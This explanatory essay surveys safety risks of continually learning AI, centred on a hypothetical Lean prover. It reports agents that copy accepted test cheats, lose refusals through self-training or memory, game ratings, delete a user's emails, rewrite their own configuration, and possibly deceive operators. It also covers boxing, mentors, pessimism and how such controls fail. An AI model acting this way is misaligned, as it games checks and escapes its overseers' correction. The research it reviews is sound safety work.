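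Chance events can push a system out of a weakly stable state, but users can also keep it there, for instance by rewarding the style they are used to. Testers can show that a system is sensitive to small initial differences by finding two nearly identical copies that diverge, and that it has another end state by finding a single run that ends somewhere new. But to show that neither problem exists, they would need to know about every state the system could reach.

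Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible for today's kinds of AI, but do not claim to have found them. One objection is that no general-purpose learner can avoid these obstacles. They reply that nobody will know until testers have studied existing systems and developers have tried designs that limit or reverse learning. Another objection is that output filters are enough. They reply that filters can still block plainly harmful text but may miss new abilities and tendencies, or catch them too late. They accept that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they could become, but point out that these tests ignore what later happens to each deployed copy, information that would help predict how it will change.

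Another objection is that testing everything after each step already works well for researchers who train systems on one task after another. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns from each user separately. Their reply is less convincing for a prover with one shared set of weights and a kernel that marks the answers, because its builders could run a large test after every update, as Cursor does. The test would show whether the prover was still good at mathematics, but it would show that the prover had started to model a firm's customers only if someone had designed the test to check for that.

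### Agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changed as AI systems trained themselves, built up memories or made their own tools. The systems mostly produced their own training data, whereas in earlier research on fine-tuning, people had usually chosen it.

Some of the models had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A prover that invented its own theorems would learn similarly. All of these models became less safe on standard tests, and Shao and colleagues stress that safety can decline even when the self-generated data contain nothing openly harmful. They tested the models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and saw a gradual decline. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level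 before self-training.

Shared features may partly explain this, since coding practice doesn't reward a model for refusing harmful requests. Another system, which taught itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own summaries in the context window, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

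In another experiment, agents could see records of past actions and the ratings those actions had received. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models copied what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. When a patient had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model behaved this way. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

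They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, though the exact timing is uncertain because each check used only ten test questions. The agent had recently given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A simulated history could easily leave out a single generous refund like this one.

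An agent can reuse a tool in a domain where the tool's method doesn't work. One agent wrote a program to find personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer data. When the agent later used it on medical records, the program missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In 25 cases designed to test for unsafe tools, agents built on eight models made or used tools unsafely about two thirds of the time. The kernel would stop the prover from using a stored lemma where its conditions did not hold, but the prover could still reuse a way of translating questions into Lean that suited physics and not medicine.

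While learning from real users, Cursor's Composer began issuing invalid commands, such as badly formed requests to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained such commands, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to finish their work object to faults that a benchmark can miss. This is reassuring for faults that annoy users, but the shipping firm would have no reason to object to a prover that had learned to predict its customers.

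### Cheating that spread between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In some experiments, agents could also read their teammates' submissions, with labels showing which ones the system had accepted. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most running the same OpenAI model, and none of the models' weights changed.

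Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them cheated too. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record, to see whether the habit would carry over. The table shows how many cheated on it.

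| How the second problem was given | Saw an accepted cheat earlier (%) | Saw an empty record earlier (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the same conversation | 70 | 32 |
| To a new agent with the first agent's notes | 39 | 32 |

Agents kept cheating within a conversation, but little of the habit carried over through written notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds if honest agents posted no warnings. But when the networks moved on to another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the problems were in programming, so the experiments show cheating spreading to new tasks but don't test whether it spreads to new domains.

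Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a training set. The prover's kernel has no faulty tests of this kind, but users can send it faulty statements. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof that is useless to the person who wanted it. A shared memory that recorded such a proof as a success could encourage the prover to look for contradictions in later problems. If the prover also trained on accepted proofs, the habit could become part of its weights.

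### Drift and deliberate steering

None of the agents in these experiments needed an attacker to change them, and attackers seem to have played no part in two incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite from other reports. In one, an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Two incidents do not show how common such failures are. But if the prover's builders kept its domain restriction in a similar configuration file, the prover could rewrite the restriction without any change to its weights.

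An attacker can also steer a system. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine someone sending a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry lessons, each of which makes a system slightly less likely to refuse dangerous ones. Shao and colleagues tested a more direct attack by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and giving agents the 371 resulting samples to turn into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of them. When the researchers told it to check whether each project was safe, it refused 69.0%.

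Frozen weights offer some protection. Transformer points out that if a model changed its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend different priorities for drift in ordinary use and for attacks. For drift, testers mainly need to know how likely typical histories are to end badly. That probability is little help against an attacker, who can look for a rare history that ends badly and follow it deliberately. Developers therefore need a monitor that detects such a history while it is happening.

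In the proof-by-contradiction example, a prover that used such proofs 10% of the time would be very unlikely to drift above 50% by chance. An attacker who supplied enough of its training problems might push it above 50%, and its use of these proofs would then keep growing even after the attacker stopped.

Such an attacker would be hard to recognise from the problems alone. Someone who wanted the prover to learn to predict customers could send the same six requests as the shipping firm, in the same order, and the prover would learn the same things.

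## Is there a provable trade-off between learning and staying within bounds?

A system improves partly by trying things it has not tried before, and some of those may do harm that nobody can undo. The prover can try any tactic inside Lean, where the worst outcome is usually a rejected step. Releasing a proof is riskier, because the builders can't take it back if it contains a fast method for breaking a cipher that banks rely on.

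Suppose each untested action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing irreversible harm. The chance of no such harm after n of them is

0.999ⁿ

which is about 37% after 1,000 actions and 0.7% after 5,000. A system can explore forever in reasonable safety only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved with every action, the total chance of harm would stay below 0.2%.

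Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives Russian roulette as the classic counterexample. The average result over many players who each play once is a poor guide to what happens to one player who keeps playing.

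### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They considered agents that must eventually do as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments,

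V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as its history h grows longer. V(h) is the future reward the agent can expect after that history, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. V*(h) is the most that any agent could expect from the same point. In one respect this is a weak demand, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it by doing as well as anyone could in the trap.

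The theorem also makes a "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum of 1. Then, for every event E, the probability is 1 that E either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or without any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues regard the second outcome as a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world.

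To see why, suppose the agent tries some plan seven times and then gives it up for good. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which an eighth attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must make the eighth attempt. The same argument applies to every later attempt. Each attempt causes E with probability at least ε, so the chance that E has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to approach the best value on average over time.

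In the proof, E can be an event other than destruction, such as the prover's first use of a network connection to copy itself to another machine. A prover that met this standard of optimality would eventually do this if opportunities kept coming up. But if the prover has no connection and can only submit Lean tactics, the event is inaccessible from the start, and the theorem holds without the prover ever leaving its domain. This doesn't make the prover incapacitated in the ordinary sense, just as a chess program isn't incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The theorem therefore allows confinement, but builders have to remove the opportunity to leave the domain, because they can't rely on such a learner to avoid using it.

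The No Heaven assumption could fail for a prover with a badly designed reward. If the prover chose its own statements and got the full reward for every valid proof, it could get the maximum reward forever by proving trivial sums, and the theorem would not imply that it must explore. The three best-known agents of this kind would explore anyway because of how they work.

### What a cautious learner gives up

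An agent can also escape the theorem by giving up the guarantee of optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two possible actions. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays nothing at first but may start to pay 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will. Trying B once at the very beginning is worthwhile, since it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B never pays rises to 102/103. With a reward one step later counting for 90% as much, another attempt is worth at most

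(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 from A. The agent has good reason to stop trying B, even though B might start paying at step 200.

*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a "self-confirming trap" in which an agent following a fixed rule of caution keeps choosing a safe action that yields no new information. The agent therefore never discovers that the alternative is better, and its losses grow in proportion to time.

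Too little caution can be worse. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents in a game with two options, one of which might be a trap. Ordinary agents whose initial beliefs badly underestimated the danger kept choosing the trapped option because its rewards were high. In a fairly safe world, however, a more cautious agent did substantially worse than the ordinary agents, so the better design depended on how dangerous the world was, which the agents did not know.

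*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the simplest case of an agent lacking the information it needs to act safely, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. However clever the agent is, it can't tell which is which without help from someone who already knows something about what is safe.

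### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The mentor, a person or a trusted program, chooses an action whenever Mentee defers. Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It isn't guaranteed to do as well as possible, so the theorem about trying everything does not apply.

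*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) added a guarantee about what the agent does on its own. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor might plausibly do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

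Now take any event E that has never happened, such as the prover answering a question about prices. For the true model of the world μ, there is a modified model that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can separate the two while E has not happened, so the modified model keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the agent includes the modified model among those it considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that

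P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gave to μ. The builders do not have to describe E or even think of it, as long as a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹¹, so the agent has to plan for the worst across 99.999999999% of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start would help, because the evidence would raise w.

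This confines the agent's behaviour. It also limits the agent's aims to some extent, since causing an unprecedented event is probably never useful by its own pessimistic estimate. It does not confine the agent's knowledge. The agent keeps a set of models of how its mentor chooses, so if the mentor is a person, the agent has the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

The protection also ends once there is a precedent. When the shipping firm first asks about prices, the pessimistic prover would probably hand the request to a staff mathematician. If the mathematician sees a valid Lean statement and proves it, the prover may answer the next such request alone. The firm's six requests could all get through like this, one at a time. The agent can also come to take an action more often than its mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or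 tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. It defers whenever the best value it can expect drops to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough, even if the reward is otherwise perfect:

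0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor does. They also prove how fast it catches up with its best mentor, whereas Cohen and Hutter showed only that their agent catches up eventually.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn from it. At step t it does so with probability t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. For γ = 0.99, a mentor chooses about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. The share tends to zero, but a system that answers a million problems would still need its mentors for most of them.

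### How often must a learner ask?

The builders would like the prover to ask for help rarely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this is possible. In its model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to that of a mentor it can ask for help. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

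Without some link between cases, no answer would help with the next input. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalisation, which means that advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If x and x′ are two inputs, using the mentor's action for x′ on x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and L is a constant (not the loss in the previous design).

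Even so, they prove that in the worst case, a learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero as decisions accumulate if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of decisions. This holds even when the mentor would avoid catastrophe every time, the inputs are drawn uniformly at random from between 0 and 1, and the learner knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the next. For example, take a million decisions, 10,000 sections and L = 1. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has no information about at least 9,000 sections, and will be wrong in about half of them. A wrong action costs at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe and on average 1 in 40,000. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, so its chance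 of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or about 1 in 77,000.

The learner needs to ask the mentor few questions if the mentor's decisions follow a rule from a family that the learner knows and could learn in the ordinary way. One sufficient condition is that the family has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in one place. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever an input is too far from every earlier question on which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits how much harm each mistake can do. As the number of decisions T grows, both the extra chance of catastrophe and the share of decisions on which the algorithm asks a question go to zero.

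They go to zero very slowly when an input has many features. With n features, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In the 2025 work, Plaut and colleagues lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and proved that the learner also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some errors are permanent. The table applies these formulas to a million decisions but leaves out constant factors, so its figures show only the rough scale.

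| Features per input | Decisions needing a question, 2024 (%) | Decisions needing a question, 2025 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 72 | 53 |
| 100 | 97 | 93 |

Describing a Lean statement would take far more than 100 features, unless most of them were irrelevant to safety. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions the learner asks, because it would not have to ask questions to cover every region.

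This approach also restricts only behaviour. A prover that followed it could read and learn anything, including how its mentor thinks, as long as it acted about as safely as the mentor would.

### The sealed room

A different proposal, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), tries to confine an agent's aims. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

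BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then the rewards for that episode are final. Taking over the world would therefore not increase its reward, even if it had learned how to do so. BoMAI still learns from one episode to the next, so it is a continual learner.

Its beliefs could spoil this. BoMAI might come to think that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the number. Such a theory would fit all its past experience if nobody had ever tampered with the memory. To make theories like this less likely, Cohen and colleagues reduce the initial weight of a world-model in proportion to

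b^ℓ

where ℓ is the memory the model needs during an episode and b is between 0 and 1. With b = ½, a model that needs 20 more bits starts with about a millionth of the weight. The researchers assume that tracking the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than tracking the room alone. Under this assumption, as b approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which outside effects earn it nothing. It also learns to collect at least as much reward as the human mentor who does its exploring.

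The guarantee doesn't limit what information the agent receives or what it knows. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that there is an outside world without ever observing it. The operator may also have to describe that world, for example by supplying data about cancer. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answers are correct. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, and these will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues think this kind of deception can be fixed, because operators can later ask for the best argument against an earlier answer.

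A version of this could work for the prover. If each problem were one episode and the kernel set the reward before anyone saw the proof, the proof's later effects could not raise that reward. Training on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, would remove this protection because the reward would then depend on people outside. But a proof that breaks a cipher does the same damage whether or not the prover had an incentive to affect the outside world.

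### Why keeping old behaviour makes new learning harder

These results concern the risks a learner takes by trying new actions. Builders who want to keep a tested system as it was face another trade-off, between stability and plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data.

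A system with a single weight w shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose an old task is done best at w = 0 and a new one at w = 1, and the error on each is the squared distance from its best value. If the builders multiply the old task's error by λ, training minimises

(w − 1)² + λw²

and settles at w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the system learns the new task perfectly and its error on the old one is 1. With λ = 9, the old error is only 0.01, but the new one is 0.81. If the two tasks used different weights, the system could do both perfectly. The conflict comes from sharing, which is also what lets a method learned in algebra help with geometry.

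The best-known result of this conflict is catastrophic forgetting, which *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, traces to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. In today's large models, forgetting is rarely sudden. *Thomson* (2026) describes a slow erosion of particular abilities that is much harder to detect. This matters for confinement because a habit of refusing questions outside mathematics, learned in earlier training, can erode too.

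Three established remedies for forgetting are replaying old examples during new training, penalising changes to the weights, and keeping separate weights for separate tasks. According to *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), recent studies suggest that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than training on sample answers does. That would favour the prover, which learns by reinforcement from whether the kernel accepts its proofs.

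Newer methods have weakened the trade-off considerably. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score words that rarely appear in the new data. A one-line change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in all seven stable tests without harming the new learning. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a new domain caused broad losses in performance, and models often stopped writing code that compiled. Models trained with subspace tuning learned the new domain equally well and stayed close to the original model's performance elsewhere.

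*Local Support Learning* (2026) describes a kind of domain restriction. The method stores each round of learning in an added set of weights, with a gate that turns them on only for inputs resembling that round's training data. It prevented forgetting in models with up to 7 billion weights. It might also stop a habit learned on the shipping firm's problems from spreading to the rest of mathematics, though the reported tests covered retained abilities rather than this kind of spread. However, the gate is a learned boundary check and would probably also turn the weights on for a graph theorist's very similar problems.

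Builders should not assume that forgetting will remove unwanted knowledge. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote invented facts into a model one after another. When the model could no longer state an earlier fact, the probabilities it gave to possible answers still contained traces of that fact. A prover that seemed to have forgotten its users' habits might likewise retain some information about them.

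A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues studied in 2024. *FIRE* (2026) lists possible warning signs, including neurons that have stopped responding and weights that keep growing. Resetting part of the network can restore its ability to learn but may also erase what the builders wanted to keep. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) suggests that the problem is smaller when tasks change gradually. So the slow shift in the shipping firm's requests, which is hard for an alarm to catch, may also be the kind of change a network follows most easily.

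Freezing the weights doesn't avoid the trade-off if the system has a memory. *Always-On Agents* points out that agents that learn by storing notes and skills still face it outside the weights, in what they store.

Researchers have also tried to define the trade-off mathematically. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes a definition by Abel and colleagues that measures plasticity by the information flowing from an agent's observations to its actions. The flow from its actions to its later observations is called empowerment. Abel and colleagues recast the old trade-off as one between plasticity and empowerment. A prover that adapts to its users has some plasticity, and one whose proofs influence what users send next has some empowerment. Neither quantity depends on whether the information is about mathematics, so limiting either would restrict the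 prover's learning without keeping it in its domain.

### How far the theorems apply to present systems

The exploration theorem assumes a system guaranteed to do as well as possible in every computable environment. No system in use has that guarantee. Composer doesn't need it, and neither would the prover. The theorem also concerns what happens over unlimited time, so it does not show that a real system must leave its domain. But if a system keeps trying new actions that each carry a fixed chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster grows with every try.

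The protections are just as idealised, because nobody can run the pessimistic agent or BoMAI in a complex world. Each would have to weigh an enormous set of world-models that includes the true one, and BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Developers can build approximations, but the proofs do not cover them.

The penalty for departing from a base model, which Kaczér and colleagues tested against emergent misalignment, shows how an approximation can fail. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that in reinforcement learning this penalty can be weak in new situations if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people. When something happens for the first time, the imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to simple actions that they would never take. The trained agent can choose those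 actions with little penalty. The total penalty is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the new event and the agent's goal, plus a few other terms. As the training data grows, the simplest event not yet seen becomes more complex, but extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they fine-tuned a real language model, though the resulting behaviour was bad but not catastrophic. In theory, a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain would avoid the problem, but the version with proven guarantees is too computationally demanding to run.

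Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know some safe action, and declining a problem is often safe. A fairly ordinary mathematician could therefore mentor an AI prover that is the best mathematician in the world, without having to judge its proofs. But the prover would do no better than that person on the problems it handed over. The mentor must also be available whenever the prover hands over a problem and must not set bad precedents, which is hard to ensure when thousands of strangers send problems every day.

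The help-seeking learners also need to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner can measure exactly how far an input is from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, but no detector can be perfect for every kind of input. The pessimistic agents don't need a separate detector, but they rely on the Bayesian calculation that nobody can carry out.

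Inside Lean, the prover needs much less of this machinery. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) proves that a controller can stay safe with high probability and limit its losses if it can repeatedly gather the information it needs without risk. The prover can do something similar by testing a million tactics against the kernel and learning from every rejection before anyone sees a result. But the kernel's checks don't show what will happen once someone uses a finished proof, so the prover can't learn which proofs to withhold through safe trials.

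## Should a deployed system be frozen, updated in checked steps, or left to learn?

Since the prover can't find out through safe trials which proofs to withhold, its builders may prefer to control whether and when it learns. They could freeze it at release, replace it now and then with a new version that someone has checked, or let it learn from every problem as it arrives.

### Learning in development, fixed products in use

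*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that even very powerful AI does not have to learn while people use it. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. People confuse these two kinds of intelligence because humans learn and perform tasks at the same time. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from performance by using a learning algorithm to train a system that does not contain the algorithm, and each version they release can stay fixed.

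A fixed product can still improve with experience. Developers collect data from many copies, use it to train a new version, test that version and then replace the old one with it. If 1,000 copies of the prover each handled 1,000 problems a day, a copy that taught itself would learn from 1,000 problems a day, while the developers could train the next version on a million. Drexler considers this advantage so strong that he thinks treating self-modification as the normal way for AI to improve would be a mistake.

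Drexler also describes general intelligence as a service that develops new services, rather than a single agent that can do everything. His examples of such services include theorem proving, translation and aircraft design. If a customer of the theorem prover wanted a contract read, the development service would build a separate product for contracts and leave the prover unchanged.

This plan restricts what each product does more than what it knows. Drexler expects broad knowledge of the world to make a translation system better at translating without giving it any other task. The plan therefore doesn't meet Kumar and Garrabrant's aim of keeping a system ignorant about people. The developers' own systems also continue to learn. Drexler accepts that such services could help people build dangerous agents.

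The separation between learning and use has also become less clear since 2019. In 2020, as Transformer recounts, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that language models can learn from their context, so a released version can learn during a conversation even though its software is fixed. To get the separation Drexler described, the prover's builders would have to clear its context after each problem and give it no memory.

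### What freezing costs

General agents that learn as they work might outcompete a collection of fixed products. Drexler replies that giving one agent the ability to do AI research makes it harder to build and no better at its job. Competition also need not force people to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, because people can take a system's advice and still decide for themselves.

General models overtook specialised ones in mathematics in 2026, which counts against training a system on only one subject. It counts much less against freezing a deployed system, because a general model can be frozen too.

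Freezing a system is probably a bigger drawback in jobs that people learn mainly by doing them. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. A new employee learns over several months which colleagues to ask and which mistakes matter. A frozen system starts each task without this knowledge unless someone writes it down, and pooled training may never supply it, because one office's habits are of little use to others.

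Transformer compares updating a model to making a driver retake the whole course to learn parallel parking. One reader called this exaggerated, because developers can continue training an existing model and mix in older data so that it forgets less. Even then, improvements would have to wait for the next release. If the prover's builders released a version every three months, a technique that one user discovered would take about six weeks on average to reach everyone else, even if training and testing took no time.

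Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Google researchers published two designs that also suggested this. In Titans, a small memory module changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In Nested Learning, some layers change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to protect the old. But the largest model built this way had only 1.3 billion weights, and the published tests did not show whether it could learn new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the model probably just forgot a little less.

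Other observers doubted that freezing was much of an obstacle. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected developers to get something indistinguishable from human learning just by scaling up existing systems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought models could transform the world without continual learning.

By late 2026, it was still unclear whether Patel's worry or the optimism at Anthropic was justified. Apart from Cursor's models, most deployed systems still learned only by storing notes. Notes may be enough for much office work. The prover needs them less, because a formal statement already contains almost everything required to prove it. Freezing the prover would therefore sacrifice less than freezing an office assistant.

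### Updating medical devices in the United States

Medical regulators have developed the most detailed rules for updating a deployed system in checked steps. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to get permission again from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in December 2022 created an exception for changes planned in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

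In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. In the 2024 edition, it asked for a limited number of specific changes, each tied to a test with a pass mark set beforehand. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain its software on more data from the same kind of patient, or to have it accept images from another make of scanner.

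The FDA checks the plan, and after that the manufacturer checks each update. The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from other hospitals. A significant update that is not in the plan, or that the manufacturer has not developed and tested as agreed, will probably need a new application. So will most changes to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and still sells the device risks having the product seized.

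These plans can cover automatic updates, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The agency said it would consider such plans case by case and suggested that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. Copies in different hospitals may change in different ways if the plan explains which local conditions would justify this. But all planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, which is a legal form of domain restriction. For example, a plan cannot allow software that looks for skin cancer to be turned into software that reads heart scans.

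Another rule deals with gradual drift. A manufacturer can often get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes were made under the plan. It can use an updated version instead only if the FDA has cleared that version in a later application. This rule can catch drift that builds up over many small changes, as can an alarm that compares each update of the prover with the version first released.

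*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a checked update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (how often it recognises people with the disease) and specificity (how often it recognises people without it). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

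Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, notes that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. A locked device can still become less accurate if its patients change, and the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual decline because no single reportable event occurs.

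### European law and aviation

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the type of system, either the provider or an independent body does the assessment.

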